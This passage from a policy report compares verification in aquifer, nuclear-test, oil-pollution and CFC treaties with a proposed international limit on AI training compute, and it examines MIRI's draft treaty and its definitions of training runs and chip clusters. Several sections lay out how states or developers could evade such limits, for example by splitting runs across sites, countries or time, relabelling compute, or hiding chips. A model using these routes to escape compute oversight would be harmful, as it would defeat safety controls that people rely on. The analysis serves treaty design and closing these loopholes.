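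Some shared aquifers may also not need a treaty. Neno Kukuric, the director of the UN-affiliated centre that publishes the world map of aquifers, told Walton that an aquifer in an unpopulated area, or one with no risk of pollution, might need only monitoring. Nobody knows enough about conditions underground to say how many aquifers fall into this group.

In the Arab region, shared aquifers outnumber shared river and lake basins. A paper on the region in UNESCO's *Transboundary Aquifers* (2022) reports that Arab states have traditionally cooperated on surface water because it is easier to access and understand, which fits the visibility explanation. It also reports that their interest in aquifers has grown as surface water has come under more stress, which suggests that need matters too.

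### The aquifers that do have agreements

The exceptions help a little in sorting out these explanations, because states have promised quite different things in different places.

| Aquifer | States | Date | Main commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genevese | France, Switzerland | 1978, renewed 2007 | Limit pumping, monitor it jointly and share the cost of recharge |
| Nubian Sandstone | Chad, Egypt, Libya, Sudan | 2000 | Monitor the aquifer and share data |
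| North-Western Sahara | Algeria, Libya, Tunisia | 2002 | Consult one another and share data |
| Guarani | Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay, Uruguay | 2010 | Cooperate on sustainable and equitable use |
| Al-Disi | Jordan, Saudi Arabia | 2015 | Keep a border zone free of wells |

Eckstein considers only the Genevese arrangement a true management agreement. It sets an annual limit on pumping and authorises a joint French and Swiss commission to monitor withdrawals and water levels. Meters record how much each side pumps. The two sides also share the cost of refilling the aquifer with river water, so both have a reason to keep the system going. Water levels have stabilised even though pumping remains high.

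This fits the visibility explanation, since people can measure what they are limiting in the one aquifer with a firm limit. But almost everything else about that aquifer also favoured an agreement. It is tiny, while the Nubian aquifer covers about 50,000 times as much land. Scientists had already studied it well when negotiations began. The neighbours are rich, get on with each other and faced the same urgent problem. Any of these conditions might have been enough to explain the agreement.

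In the Sahara, the need was pressing but measurement was poor. Libya gets nearly all its fresh water from the Nubian aquifer, which receives almost no new water, so what is pumped out is not replaced. Egypt and Libya pump heavily, while wells in Chad and Sudan often fail to reach the water. The four states have set up a joint body and an online portal for sharing data, but they have not agreed how much each may take. Gaps in the data still make it hard to judge whether their cooperation has conserved any water. The three states that share the North-Western Sahara aquifer have also learned a good deal about it together, but demand has grown faster than their efforts to save water.

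The Guarani agreement is unusual because the four governments acted before they had a serious shortage. An internationally funded project mapped the aquifer between 2002 and 2009, and the governments signed in 2010. This suggests that states can agree without a crisis or an open dispute over an aquifer, and that learning about the resource can help them do so. But the commitments are general, Brazil does about 94 per cent of the pumping, and ratification took around a decade.

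Jordan and Saudi Arabia restrict pumping without measuring all of it. Their agreement bans groundwater use in a protected area near the border. Checking whether a well exists is much easier than measuring how much water it produces, at least in a limited strip of desert. But the protected area covers only a small part of the aquifer.

Three of the five aquifer treaties that Eckstein says are in force concern the Al-Disi, Nubian and North-Western Sahara aquifers, which all receive little or no new water. Need explains better than visibility why these states reached agreements when others didn't, since desert groundwater is no easier to see than groundwater elsewhere. Measurement seems to matter more for what states are then willing to promise: they share data when they know little, ban wells in places where they can check, and limit volumes only where they have meters.

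That reading rests on five cases, so it could easily be wrong. The best-studied aquifers also tend to be ones that already have some arrangement, which makes it hard to learn why the others don't. A proper test would compare aquifers that differ only in how well people can measure them, with similar demand and similar relations between the neighbours, but there are too few agreements to do this.

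### Whether satellites have led to more agreements

The GRACE satellite mission, which began in 2002, comes closer to a natural experiment. Its two satellites flew one behind the other and measured tiny changes in the distance between them as the gravity below them varied. A region's gravity weakens slightly when it loses a lot of groundwater, so scientists could estimate the loss without drilling wells or getting anyone's permission. If shared aquifers had few treaties mainly because groundwater is hard to observe, GRACE should have made agreements easier to reach.

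There is little sign that it has led to more agreements. The Guarani agreement grew out of a mapping project on the ground. The Statistics Division reports that the Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, Mauritania and Senegal have begun adopting a legal framework for the aquifer they share, and it links this to a UN exercise in which countries report on their shared waters. That account comes from the agencies that run the exercise, which have some interest in crediting it. The total number of aquifer agreements has remained very small.

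However, GRACE only helps estimate ΔS, the overall change in storage in the water budget above, across a large region. It does not measure P₁ or P₂, so it can show that an aquifer is shrinking but not which country is responsible. Albrecht and colleagues note that the local data needed to supplement it are often missing. GRACE is also far too coarse for an aquifer as small as the Genevese. Its record is therefore evidence against the idea that any improvement in visibility will produce treaties, but only weak evidence against the idea that states need to know who took what.

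### The UN's draft rules

The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that drafts international rules, began work on shared aquifers in 2002 and completed 19 draft articles in 2008, meant to give states a common starting point. The articles would require states to use shared aquifers equitably and reasonably, avoid causing each other significant harm, cooperate, and exchange data regularly. They also cover aquifers with no link to a river or lake, which the Watercourses Convention leaves out.

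According to its *Shared natural resources (Law of transboundary aquifers)*, the International Law Commission proposed that the General Assembly first take note of the articles and encourage neighbouring countries to make their own arrangements based on them. Later, the Assembly would consider turning the articles into a binding convention. The Assembly took the first step in December 2008 but has not taken the second. It returned to the subject in 2011, 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and since 2013 its resolutions have commended the articles to governments as guidance. Before the 2016 debate, Eckstein told Walton not to expect anything groundbreaking, because few countries had enough experience of managing a shared aquifer to commit themselves to definite rules.

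Some governments object to any general convention. The United Nations' *Delegates Finish Consideration of International Trade Commission Report* describes a 2019 debate in which Israel's delegate argued that aquifers differ too much for one set of rules, while Portugal's wanted a framework convention. There is also a legal dispute over whether the sovereignty principle in the articles is consistent with existing law on rivers. The United Nations' *Programme of work* for the Assembly's legal committee scheduled the next debate for 4 November 2026.

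The slow progress on aquifers is only modest evidence that low visibility delays agreement, because the Watercourses Convention also took 44 years from first draft to entry into force. On the same timetable, an aquifer convention begun in 2002 would take effect in 2046. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to write a general treaty on AI training first and fill in the details later.

### How far the comparison with AI chips holds

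The strongest similarity is that it is hard to tell who did what. Sales records may show that a country has a million AI chips, just as GRACE can show that a region is losing water, but neither shows what any particular user did. A state that expects to benefit from a large training project may also want to avoid measurement, for much the same reason as a state that pumps more than its share of an aquifer.

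AI chips are much easier to account for than groundwater in one respect, because they come from only a few suppliers. An agreement could start counting chips at the factory and try to follow each one from there. Rain can't be tracked this way, and the inflow to an aquifer is often little more than an educated guess.

Chips are harder to govern than aquifers because there is less time to act. An aquifer usually declines over years or decades, so neighbours can begin by sharing data and tighten the rules as they learn. A large training run may take 100 days, so monitoring that took ten years to detect a problem would be of little use.

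Training compute also has no natural total to divide. Libya and Egypt can at least argue over shares of the Nubian aquifer, because water that one pumps is no longer there for the other, but one country's use of chips doesn't use up another's. Countries would limit training because of what the finished model might do, and they would have to choose the limit without a physical measure like a falling water level to base it on.

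The most important difference is that chips can move. A state can hide its pumping records but can't move the aquifer, so maps of groundwater tend to get better over time. A map of chips could be wrong within a month if someone moved them to evade inspection. The Genevese meters work because the well owners are known and let officials read them. A government that wanted to break an agreement on AI training could let inspectors read every meter at its declared sites and do the forbidden work somewhere else.

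## How earlier treaties covered what inspectors could not see

Long before AI, governments had to regulate activities that inspectors could not see. Negotiators left underground tests out of the first nuclear test ban because they couldn't agree on how to check for them. Tanker captains could dump oil far out at sea, so negotiators added rules about the ship's equipment, which an inspector can look at in port. Factories could secretly make a banned gas. That ban relied on each country's own reports, but scientists could measure how much of the gas was in the air and trace it back to where it came from.

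### Leaving underground tests out of the treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. Other countries could easily detect a test in the open air, because it spread radioactive fallout that they could collect. An underground explosion keeps most of its radioactive material in the ground. It shakes the earth, but so do thousands of small earthquakes every year, and scientists using the seismographs of the time often couldn't tell the two apart.

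*Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) describes how President Eisenhower convened a conference of experts in the summer of 1958 to find out whether violations of a nuclear test ban could be detected. After two months, the experts concluded that a network of monitoring stations could verify a complete ban, and recommended an international organisation that could carry out inspections if needed. Negotiations then stalled over the inspections. The Americans insisted on them, while the Soviet government feared that the inspectors would be spies and wanted to agree on a treaty first and settle verification later.

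At the end of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many on-site inspections a nuclear test ban should allow. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would accept two or three, and the Americans wanted more. Officials in President Kennedy's administration also disagreed among themselves about how many they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. When negotiators met in Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev ruled out any inspections. The negotiators turned instead to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, an approach that Moscow had rejected in 1961, and finished it in ten days. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections.

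The Limited Test Ban Treaty achieved its main aim of reducing fallout, although France went on testing above ground until 1974 and China until 1980. It did little to slow weapons development. Kennedy had won the support of American military leaders by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories, and underground testing continued for three decades. Kimball and Boese add that the treaty weakened the campaign for a complete ban, because it ended the part of the arms race that the public could see and most disliked.

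In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a second agreement, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side now had to measure the other's explosions as well as detect them. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion, Y, from the magnitude of the tremor, m, using a formula of the form

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

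where a and b depend on the local rock. The main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, sat on hard, old rock that carries shock waves better than the rock under the American site in Nevada, so an explosion of the same size produced a larger reading. If b is 0.8 and an analyst's value for a is too low by 0.4, the estimate of Y comes out too high by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.8), or about three. A legal test could look like a gross violation.

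In the 1980s, the American government said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, but many seismologists thought the readings were consistent with compliance. In 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. The treaty entered into force in 1990, 16 years after the signing, with a new protocol that allowed on-site measurements of the larger tests.

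Seismic monitoring improved greatly over the same period. In the 1960s, the United States paid for a worldwide network of about 120 standard seismographs, and researchers learned that an earthquake usually produces stronger waves along the earth's surface than an explosion of similar magnitude. By the 1990s, governments were ready to negotiate the ban they had failed to agree on in 1963. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits every nuclear explosion, including underground ones. The negotiating body in Geneva worked by consensus and failed to reach it, so the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by a vote, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026).

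Floyd (2026), in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future*, writes that the treaty's monitoring system has more than 300 stations and laboratories in over 90 countries and can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tons of TNT. That is one three-hundredth of the 1974 limit. Floyd heads the organisation that runs the system, so he has a reason to praise it, but the system did detect every test that North Korea announced. More than 90 per cent of the 337 planned facilities are working, according to Kommersant's Russian explainer on the treaty, *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*.

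The treaty is still not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the treaty had 179 parties at the end of August 2026. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed but not ratified it, India, Pakistan and North Korea had done neither, and Russia had revoked its ratification in 2023. Even so, there have been fewer than a dozen nuclear explosions in the past three decades, compared with more than 2,000 before.

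Late in 2025, President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests, which both countries deny. Data from the monitoring stations may not be enough to settle a dispute about very small explosions, and the treaty's on-site inspections can't begin until it enters into force. Better detection has removed most of the technical obstacle to checking a full ban, but the political obstacle remains because some states want to keep the option of testing.

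An agreement on AI could follow the 1963 example by limiting training in large data centres and leaving out training split across small sites until someone can detect it. That would be much quicker to negotiate, but some developers would probably switch to split training, as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground. For now the switch would be expensive, because splitting a run across many sites takes extra FLOP. If that penalty shrank, the exemption would do more harm.

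Waiting for better detection also worked better for nuclear tests than it might for AI. The way rock carries shock waves doesn't change, so every improvement in seismographs after 1963 brought detection closer. Training methods keep changing, and low-communication training has recently made inspectors' work harder. Drafters who leave distributed training out of an agreement can't assume it will become easier to detect, so they would need at least a fixed date for revisiting the exclusion.

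The 1974 treaty is a closer match for a limit on FLOP, because both depend on estimating a quantity from an indirect reading, such as the strength of a tremor or a data centre's electricity use. The 1988 exchange suggests a way to make such estimates more accurate: each party could carry out a training run of known size at a declared site while the other takes measurements, and both could use the results to correct their estimates elsewhere. This would help them measure sites they already know about, but not find others.

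### Checking the ship instead of the sea

After a tanker delivers its oil, it needs ballast to stay stable on the way back. Until the 1950s, crews filled some of the empty cargo tanks with seawater and washed out the rest, then pumped the oily mixture overboard before the next port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that about 0.4 per cent of the cargo was left in the tanks, or 400 tons for an average tanker. Across the world's fleet, this came to a million tons or more a year, twice as much as accidents spilled.

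The main treaty on pollution from ships, MARPOL, limits these discharges in three ways. Within 50 miles of a coast, and in specially protected areas, a tanker may release only water that leaves no visible trace of oil. Elsewhere it may release up to 60 litres of oil per mile. Over a whole return voyage, it may release no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity. For a tanker that carries 100,000 tons, the voyage limit is about 6.7 tons instead of the usual 400, so full compliance would have almost ended the problem.

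Aircraft and naval patrols enforce the first two limits, but the ocean is large and a captain can choose when to pump. A pilot who spots a slick far from shore can't easily tell whether the ship released 50 litres per mile or 80, and only the state where the ship is registered can prosecute a discharge there. The limit for the whole voyage is easier to check, because a tanker that arrives to load with clean tanks has almost certainly dumped the residue. But this check has to happen in the countries that export oil, and the countries that complained most were those with polluted beaches.

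MARPOL also has rules about equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only ballast water, so the water never mixes with oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil rather than seawater. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one of the two, those built between 1980 and 1982 needed segregated tanks, and those built later needed both. An inspector could check for the required equipment in any port or while the ship was under construction, and a port state could detain a ship that lacked it.

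On cost alone, one might have expected owners to accept the discharge limits and evade the equipment rules. Segregated tanks added about $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, with no benefit to the owner. Careful handling of the residue could save $17,000 a voyage in oil, and the oil companies supported the discharge limits. (The saving went to whoever owned the oil, often a different company from the one that ran the ship, so many operators still had a reason to dump it.)

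Tanker owners obeyed the equipment rules far more than captains obeyed the discharge limits. *Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) used this contrast to study why states and companies comply with treaties. It is usually hard to know whether a treaty changed behaviour, because treaties bind different countries at different times. Here both kinds of rule applied to the same countries over the same period, and the industry had strong economic reasons to break both. Mitchell therefore attributes the difference in compliance to the design of the rules.

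The equipment rules worked partly because anyone who boarded a ship could see whether it had the equipment. A port state could detain a ship on its own, and an idle tanker costs its owner a lot of money. Enforcement was cheap because governments could rely on existing inspections and institutions. The rules also prevented violations instead of punishing them afterwards. A captain decides whether to dump oily water on every voyage, but an owner decides about tanks once, with the shipyard's knowledge, and after that there is much less oily water to dump.

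This is persuasive, though two sets of rules from one industry can't rule out every other explanation. The equipment rules also had a more powerful sponsor. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell, 1993) describes how the United States replaced Britain as the leading advocate of regulation after more than 15 years of failed policies. The United States had stronger preferences and far more influence over other countries. Most shipping states opposed compulsory equipment and accepted it largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. Owners may have complied partly because they knew the United States cared about this rule in particular.

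Compliance with an equipment rule also does not guarantee a clean sea. In 2002, the OECD estimated that illegal routine discharges released more than eight times as much oil each year as the Exxon Valdez spill. MARPOL kept its discharge limits alongside the equipment rules, which was sensible because a ship with the right tanks can still dump oil from elsewhere on board.

An AI agreement would apply the same idea by regulating hardware that inspectors can look at, rather than the FLOP used to train a particular model. It could require any site with more than a certain number of chips to register, whatever the chips are used for. It could also cap how much data groups of chips may exchange (an interconnect limit), so that they can run finished models but can't take part in large-scale training. Under either rule, inspectors would not have to work out how the chips had been used in the past.

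A substitute rule works only while the forbidden activity depends on what the rule controls. Tankers dumped oily water largely because they carried ballast in dirty tanks, and separate tanks removed the cause. Distributed training used to depend almost as heavily on fast links between sites, but the participants in Covenant-72B managed without them. A cap on link speed that left room for ordinary business traffic would hinder conventional training but might not stop a run like Covenant-72B. Redesigning chips to prevent training is harder than redesigning tankers, because training and inference use much the same arithmetic.

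A tanker also has to dock to earn money, so an inspector can eventually board it, but a chip can spend its whole working life in one locked building. Shipyards have a closer counterpart in the few factories that make advanced chips. A rule applied there would reach every new chip before it disappeared from view, but it would miss the millions already in use, just as MARPOL's strictest equipment rules applied only to new ships.

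### Measuring the gas and tracing it back

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam. It destroys the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required all countries to stop producing it by 2010. Governments report their own production to a UN secretariat, and from 2006 the reported total was close to zero. A plant that secretly makes CFC-11 looks much like any other small chemical works, so the reports were hard to check on site.

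The gas itself is easy to find, because it spreads through the whole atmosphere and stays there for decades. If M is the amount in the air, E is the amount people release each year and τ is the average time before sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys it, then

dM/dt = E − M/τ

This calculation works like an aquifer's water budget, except that scientists know most of the terms. Between 2002 and 2012, the air held about 6 million tonnes of CFC-11. With an atmospheric lifetime (τ) of 57.5 years, about 104,000 tonnes disappeared each year. The measured total fell by only about 50,000 tonnes a year, so emissions must have been about 54,000 tonnes a year. Nearly all of this could have come from slow leaks in old foam and equipment.

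Emissions should then have declined as the old foam ran out. But Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that after 2012 the amount of CFC-11 in the air fell only half as fast as before, which implied that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. Because the result depended on a small change in a slow trend, they looked for other explanations. Unusual winds in the upper atmosphere could account for up to half of the apparent rise. For old foam to account for the measurements, its leak rate would have had to double in 15 years, which seemed improbable, so the remaining explanation was unreported new production.

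The same measurements showed roughly where the new CFC-11 was coming from. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by half, so the new source was in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn air with extra CFC-11 also began to carry extra amounts of other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia. Those gases had risen and fallen together for years, but CFC-11 followed the same pattern only after 2012.

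Measurements made in Hawaii are too distant to show which province the emissions came from. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are close enough to detect individual plumes of pollution. They used computer models and weather data to trace where the air had been before it reached each station, then calculated which pattern of emissions on the ground best matched the measured peaks. According to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the increase came mainly from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which explains at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, but nobody has located the source of the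 rest.

Investigators on the ground had reached a similar conclusion. In 2018 the campaign group EIA found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among Chinese foam manufacturers, according to its *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. It later tested foam from three Chinese companies, and every sample contained the gas. Caixin Global's *China continues to dispute mounting CFC pollution evidence* (2019) reports that China was still disputing the evidence in June 2019. China's own inspections found only small amounts of production, but the government also announced tougher enforcement.

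Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China in 2019 were about 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average. Exposure and enforcement probably caused most of the decline. But eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride, which is used to make CFC-11, began to fall a year or two before its CFC-11 emissions did, so some producers may have stopped before the first study came out in May 2018.

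The case suggests that a treaty can survive secret violations, but the violators were apparently companies, and the Chinese government had little to gain by protecting them. A government that had ordered the production itself would have been much less likely to stop it because of a scientific paper. The method was also slow, as the first publication came more than five years after the rise began. And it never showed how much CFC-11 the factories had made, because most of the gas stays trapped in the foam at first. Estimates run from 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year.

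No sensor can do for AI training what air sampling does for CFC-11, because a training run releases nothing distinctive that spreads around the world. The nearest thing to a measurable total is chip production. If P is the number of chips that factories have made, D the number that parties have declared and X the number that have broken or been scrapped, the number of undeclared chips is

U = P − D − X

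A large U would warn the parties that something was wrong, as the slow decline of CFC-11 did.

This sum would have to be far more accurate than the one for CFC-11. Montzka and colleagues detected a rise of about a quarter in global emissions, but they would have struggled to detect a rise of a tenth. Even a small gap in the records of scrapped chips would matter, because in December 2025 one per cent of the world's AI computing power was enough for 40 simultaneous 100-day runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. It was not enough for a single 100-day run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the record-keeping requirements would be much more reasonable with a higher limit. Chips can also be counted more exactly than a gas in the atmosphere can be measured, because they are separate objects with serial numbers.

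Tracing would be the weaker part of this method if it were applied to chips. Wind carried CFC-11 from the factories to the monitoring stations, and investigators could use weather records to work out its route. A missing chip leaves no such trail, so investigators would have to rely on invoices, shipping documents and the last known owner. A chip can also be fully accounted for and still be used in a forbidden training run, whereas making any new CFC-11 for foam was itself a violation.

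Outsiders can also check the atmospheric total more easily than the total for chip production. Several laboratories sampled the air independently, and China couldn't prevent stations in South Korea and Japan from measuring what blew across the sea. Figures for chip production come from the manufacturers and the governments that host them. A state that distrusted those figures would need access to the factories, or at least to their suppliers' records.

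## Choosing what the agreement counts and writing the definition

The drafters of an agreement on AI training first have to choose what it will limit. They could cap training runs, the capabilities of finished models, the chips that one party holds, or the size of a cluster or facility. No single choice works well, because the quantities most closely tied to the danger are hard to observe, and the ones that inspectors can observe most easily are also the easiest to split into pieces that each stay under the limit.

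| What the agreement limits | Can inspectors see it? | How closely it tracks the danger | Does splitting get round it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of a model | Only by testing the model once it exists | Very closely | No |
| FLOP in a training run | Only indirectly | Fairly closely | Not on paper |
| Chips held by one party | With good records | Loosely | No, if all holdings count together |
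| Size of a cluster | Once they are on site | Loosely | Yes |
| Size of a facility | Yes, if it is large | Very loosely | Yes |

An agreement therefore probably needs two kinds of limit, one on training runs to define what is forbidden and one on hardware to give inspectors something to check. The treaty on oil tankers combined discharge limits with equipment rules for much the same reason.

### Training runs

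The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a draft treaty for this purpose, to be led by the United States and China. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, calls it the most restrictive proposal in the literature. Its limits are well below those already in law:

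| Rule | Limit in FLOP | What applies above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10²² | Advance approval and monitoring |
| MIRI's draft | 10²³ | Ban on further training of an existing model |
| MIRI's draft | 10²⁴ | Ban on any training run |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Safety evaluations and adversarial testing |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reporting |

The European and Californian limits only determine which developers have extra duties. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have outlawed DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed that limit by mid-2025. They set it this low because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the model is dangerous, and because better methods get more out of the same compute every year.

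FLOP are only a rough guide to what a model can do. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used less computing for the first stage of training GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss some very capable models. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that the company has recommended 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the lower limit to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation a little easier to trust. But a lower limit is harder to enforce.

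As written, all these limits already cover distributed training. The MIRI draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. The definition doesn't depend on where the chips are, so a run across 100 sites still counts as one run. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that the draft therefore banned such runs from the start. The remaining problem is detection, since the owner of one small site could deny taking part in a larger run, so a broader ban would achieve little.

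Drafters should still settle a few points of wording, including how the limits apply when several countries host parts of the same run. Under the draft, each party promises not to let anyone within its jurisdiction conduct a run above the limits. If two countries each hosted 6 × 10²³ FLOP of one run, each could argue that nothing above 10²⁴ FLOP had happened on its territory. Adding "in whole or in part" would fix this.

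A developer can also split training over time by stopping below the limit and continuing later under another name. The EU AI Act counts the cumulative computing used to train a model, and SB 53 includes later fine-tuning. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training, but it doesn't make clear whether several rounds of further training on the same model count together. They should, because otherwise a developer could get around the limit by keeping each round below it.

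The draft counts reinforcement learning as training but doesn't specify whether generating the model's attempts counts too. For INTELLECT-2, generating the attempts took four times as much computing as the training itself, so including them makes the run five times as large. Counting the attempts is safer, since developers could otherwise report most of their computing as inference.

The draft has a good rule for number formats. An H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a developer might want to count each 8-bit operation as half an operation. Scher and colleagues count whichever total is higher, the operations the chips performed or the 16-bit equivalent.

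### Capabilities

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Testing the model afterwards is too late if the aim is to stop anyone from creating it.

According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Jakub Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, which they can measure during training. Developers would not cross these limits until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, did not name a first limit.

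Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but doubts that the measure can support a limit by itself. The measure describes a model after the first stage of training, when it has only learned to predict text, so it leaves out everything reinforcement learning adds. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that OpenAI's o3 had a loss (a logarithmic form of perplexity) of 0.902 and scored 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A minimum loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

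Perplexity scores from different developers are also hard to compare because, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, they depend on the test data and on how the software divides text into tokens. The same article quotes Tenobrus, who works at the evaluation group METR, saying that perplexity is still a much better guide than compute alone. That seems right for leading companies, where much of the recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

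Measuring a model doesn't help with a hidden training run, because it requires access to the model. Kaplan would combine several methods, including tests of finished models and outside auditors working inside companies. These could be very useful at declared sites, but they all require regulators to know about the developer.

### Chips and how their owners use them

The great advantage of limiting the number of chips a party may hold is that moving them to smaller sites doesn't change the total. The disadvantage is that the total is a poor measure of training, since the same chips can spend all their time answering customers' questions. A low limit would therefore stop a lot of harmless activity, and a high one would leave room for a dangerous training run.

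An agreement could instead limit how much computing goes to a particular use. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose this in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. AI companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing, an independent auditor would verify the figures, and the share that goes to making models more capable would then be capped. In their example, that share falls from 64 per cent to 19 per cent, and the share that serves customers rises from 19 per cent to 51 per cent. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year.

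Companies would have a reason to relabel or adjust their work so that the agreement doesn't count it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, therefore want a definition that still works when companies do this. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. The simplest definition that meets their criteria counts everything an AI company does, but it would give companies no reason to shift computing towards safety research.

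Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little computing as negligible. This is sensible for a company's accounts, where an auditor can see all the activities together. A treaty would need to apply this rule more carefully, because each site in a split training run may look negligible when inspectors consider it alone.

### Clusters and facilities

Large facilities are the easiest to find, but their size is a poor measure of how much AI training happens in them. A bank's data centre may use as much electricity as an AI company's, and a developer can spread its chips across several smaller buildings.

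An unusual provision in the MIRI draft addresses part of this problem by barring parties from housing their chips in so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible. The coalition's technical body can also require them to consolidate further. The provision limits the number of sites rather than their size, so a party that spreads its chips more widely is more likely to break the rule.

Cluster limits are closer to what matters for training, because they account for computing speed. An American executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, set a very high limit. According to Rahman, the order and the rule proposed to implement it required companies to report clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had links faster than 300 gigabits per second. That speed is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. A cluster just below the limit, running at half speed,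 could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 23 days. Developers also had to report runs of that size, but the cluster rule would not have helped the government catch a developer who used such a cluster and didn't report the run.

### The draft's definition of a covered chip cluster

The MIRI draft sets its cluster limit more than 6,000 times lower. Each party would have to register every "covered chip cluster", keep it in a declared facility and allow monitoring. The definition covers chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s if at least one of these is true:

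- The chips are in the same place.
- The links between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total.
- The chips are networked to work on the same tasks.

Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 as a compromise. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, and very few individuals owned that many, so hobbyists would not break the rule by accident. A lower limit would make hidden training harder but also give governments many more small sites to find. Scher and colleagues think the limit might eventually have to fall to eight.

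The definition sensibly avoids relying on a sharp distinction between AI chips and other advanced chips. Chips count if their owner could set them up for AI and they exceed the limit. But the text covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster", and the three conditions define only a networked cluster. Read literally, "any set" could include chips in different countries that have never exchanged data. The examples in the draft suggest a narrower meaning, which a final text should state explicitly.

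Location is the easiest condition to check. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would be covered, while two would not, since they have exactly 16 chips. But the draft doesn't define "the same place". Many companies rent space in shared data centres, and ten tenants with one of these servers each would have 80 H100s in one building. It seems excessive to treat these as a single cluster if none of the tenants can use the others' chips. But an owner shouldn't be able to avoid registration by putting half the chips in the building next door.

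The limit on link speed is outdated. MIRI explains that the draft set it at 25 gigabits per second because that was faster than almost any connection outside a data centre and slower than the links that AI clusters normally use. Participants in Covenant-72B needed less than half a per cent of that speed, and Google's run across four regions needed at most a fifth of it on each link. The draft adds the links together, so 250 machines with connections of 100 megabits per second would reach the limit, but an inspector would have to know about all of them to add them up.

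The third condition, joint work, covers a distributed run at any link speed. The definition therefore covers low-communication training mainly through this condition, which is the hardest to prove.

Several rules about conduct support the definition. Owners of smaller sets of chips may keep them outside declared facilities, but they may not link them into a covered cluster, move them between sites to defeat monitoring or use them for banned training. Parties may not break up an existing cluster to avoid registration. These rules would be more useful after an investigation has uncovered a scheme than for starting an investigation, because most of them require evidence of what the owner did with the chips or meant to do. The rule against breaking up clusters also does not cover an owner who bought the chips in small lots from the beginning.

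### What one unregistered cluster can do

The amount of training that a cluster can do is

C = n × s × u × t

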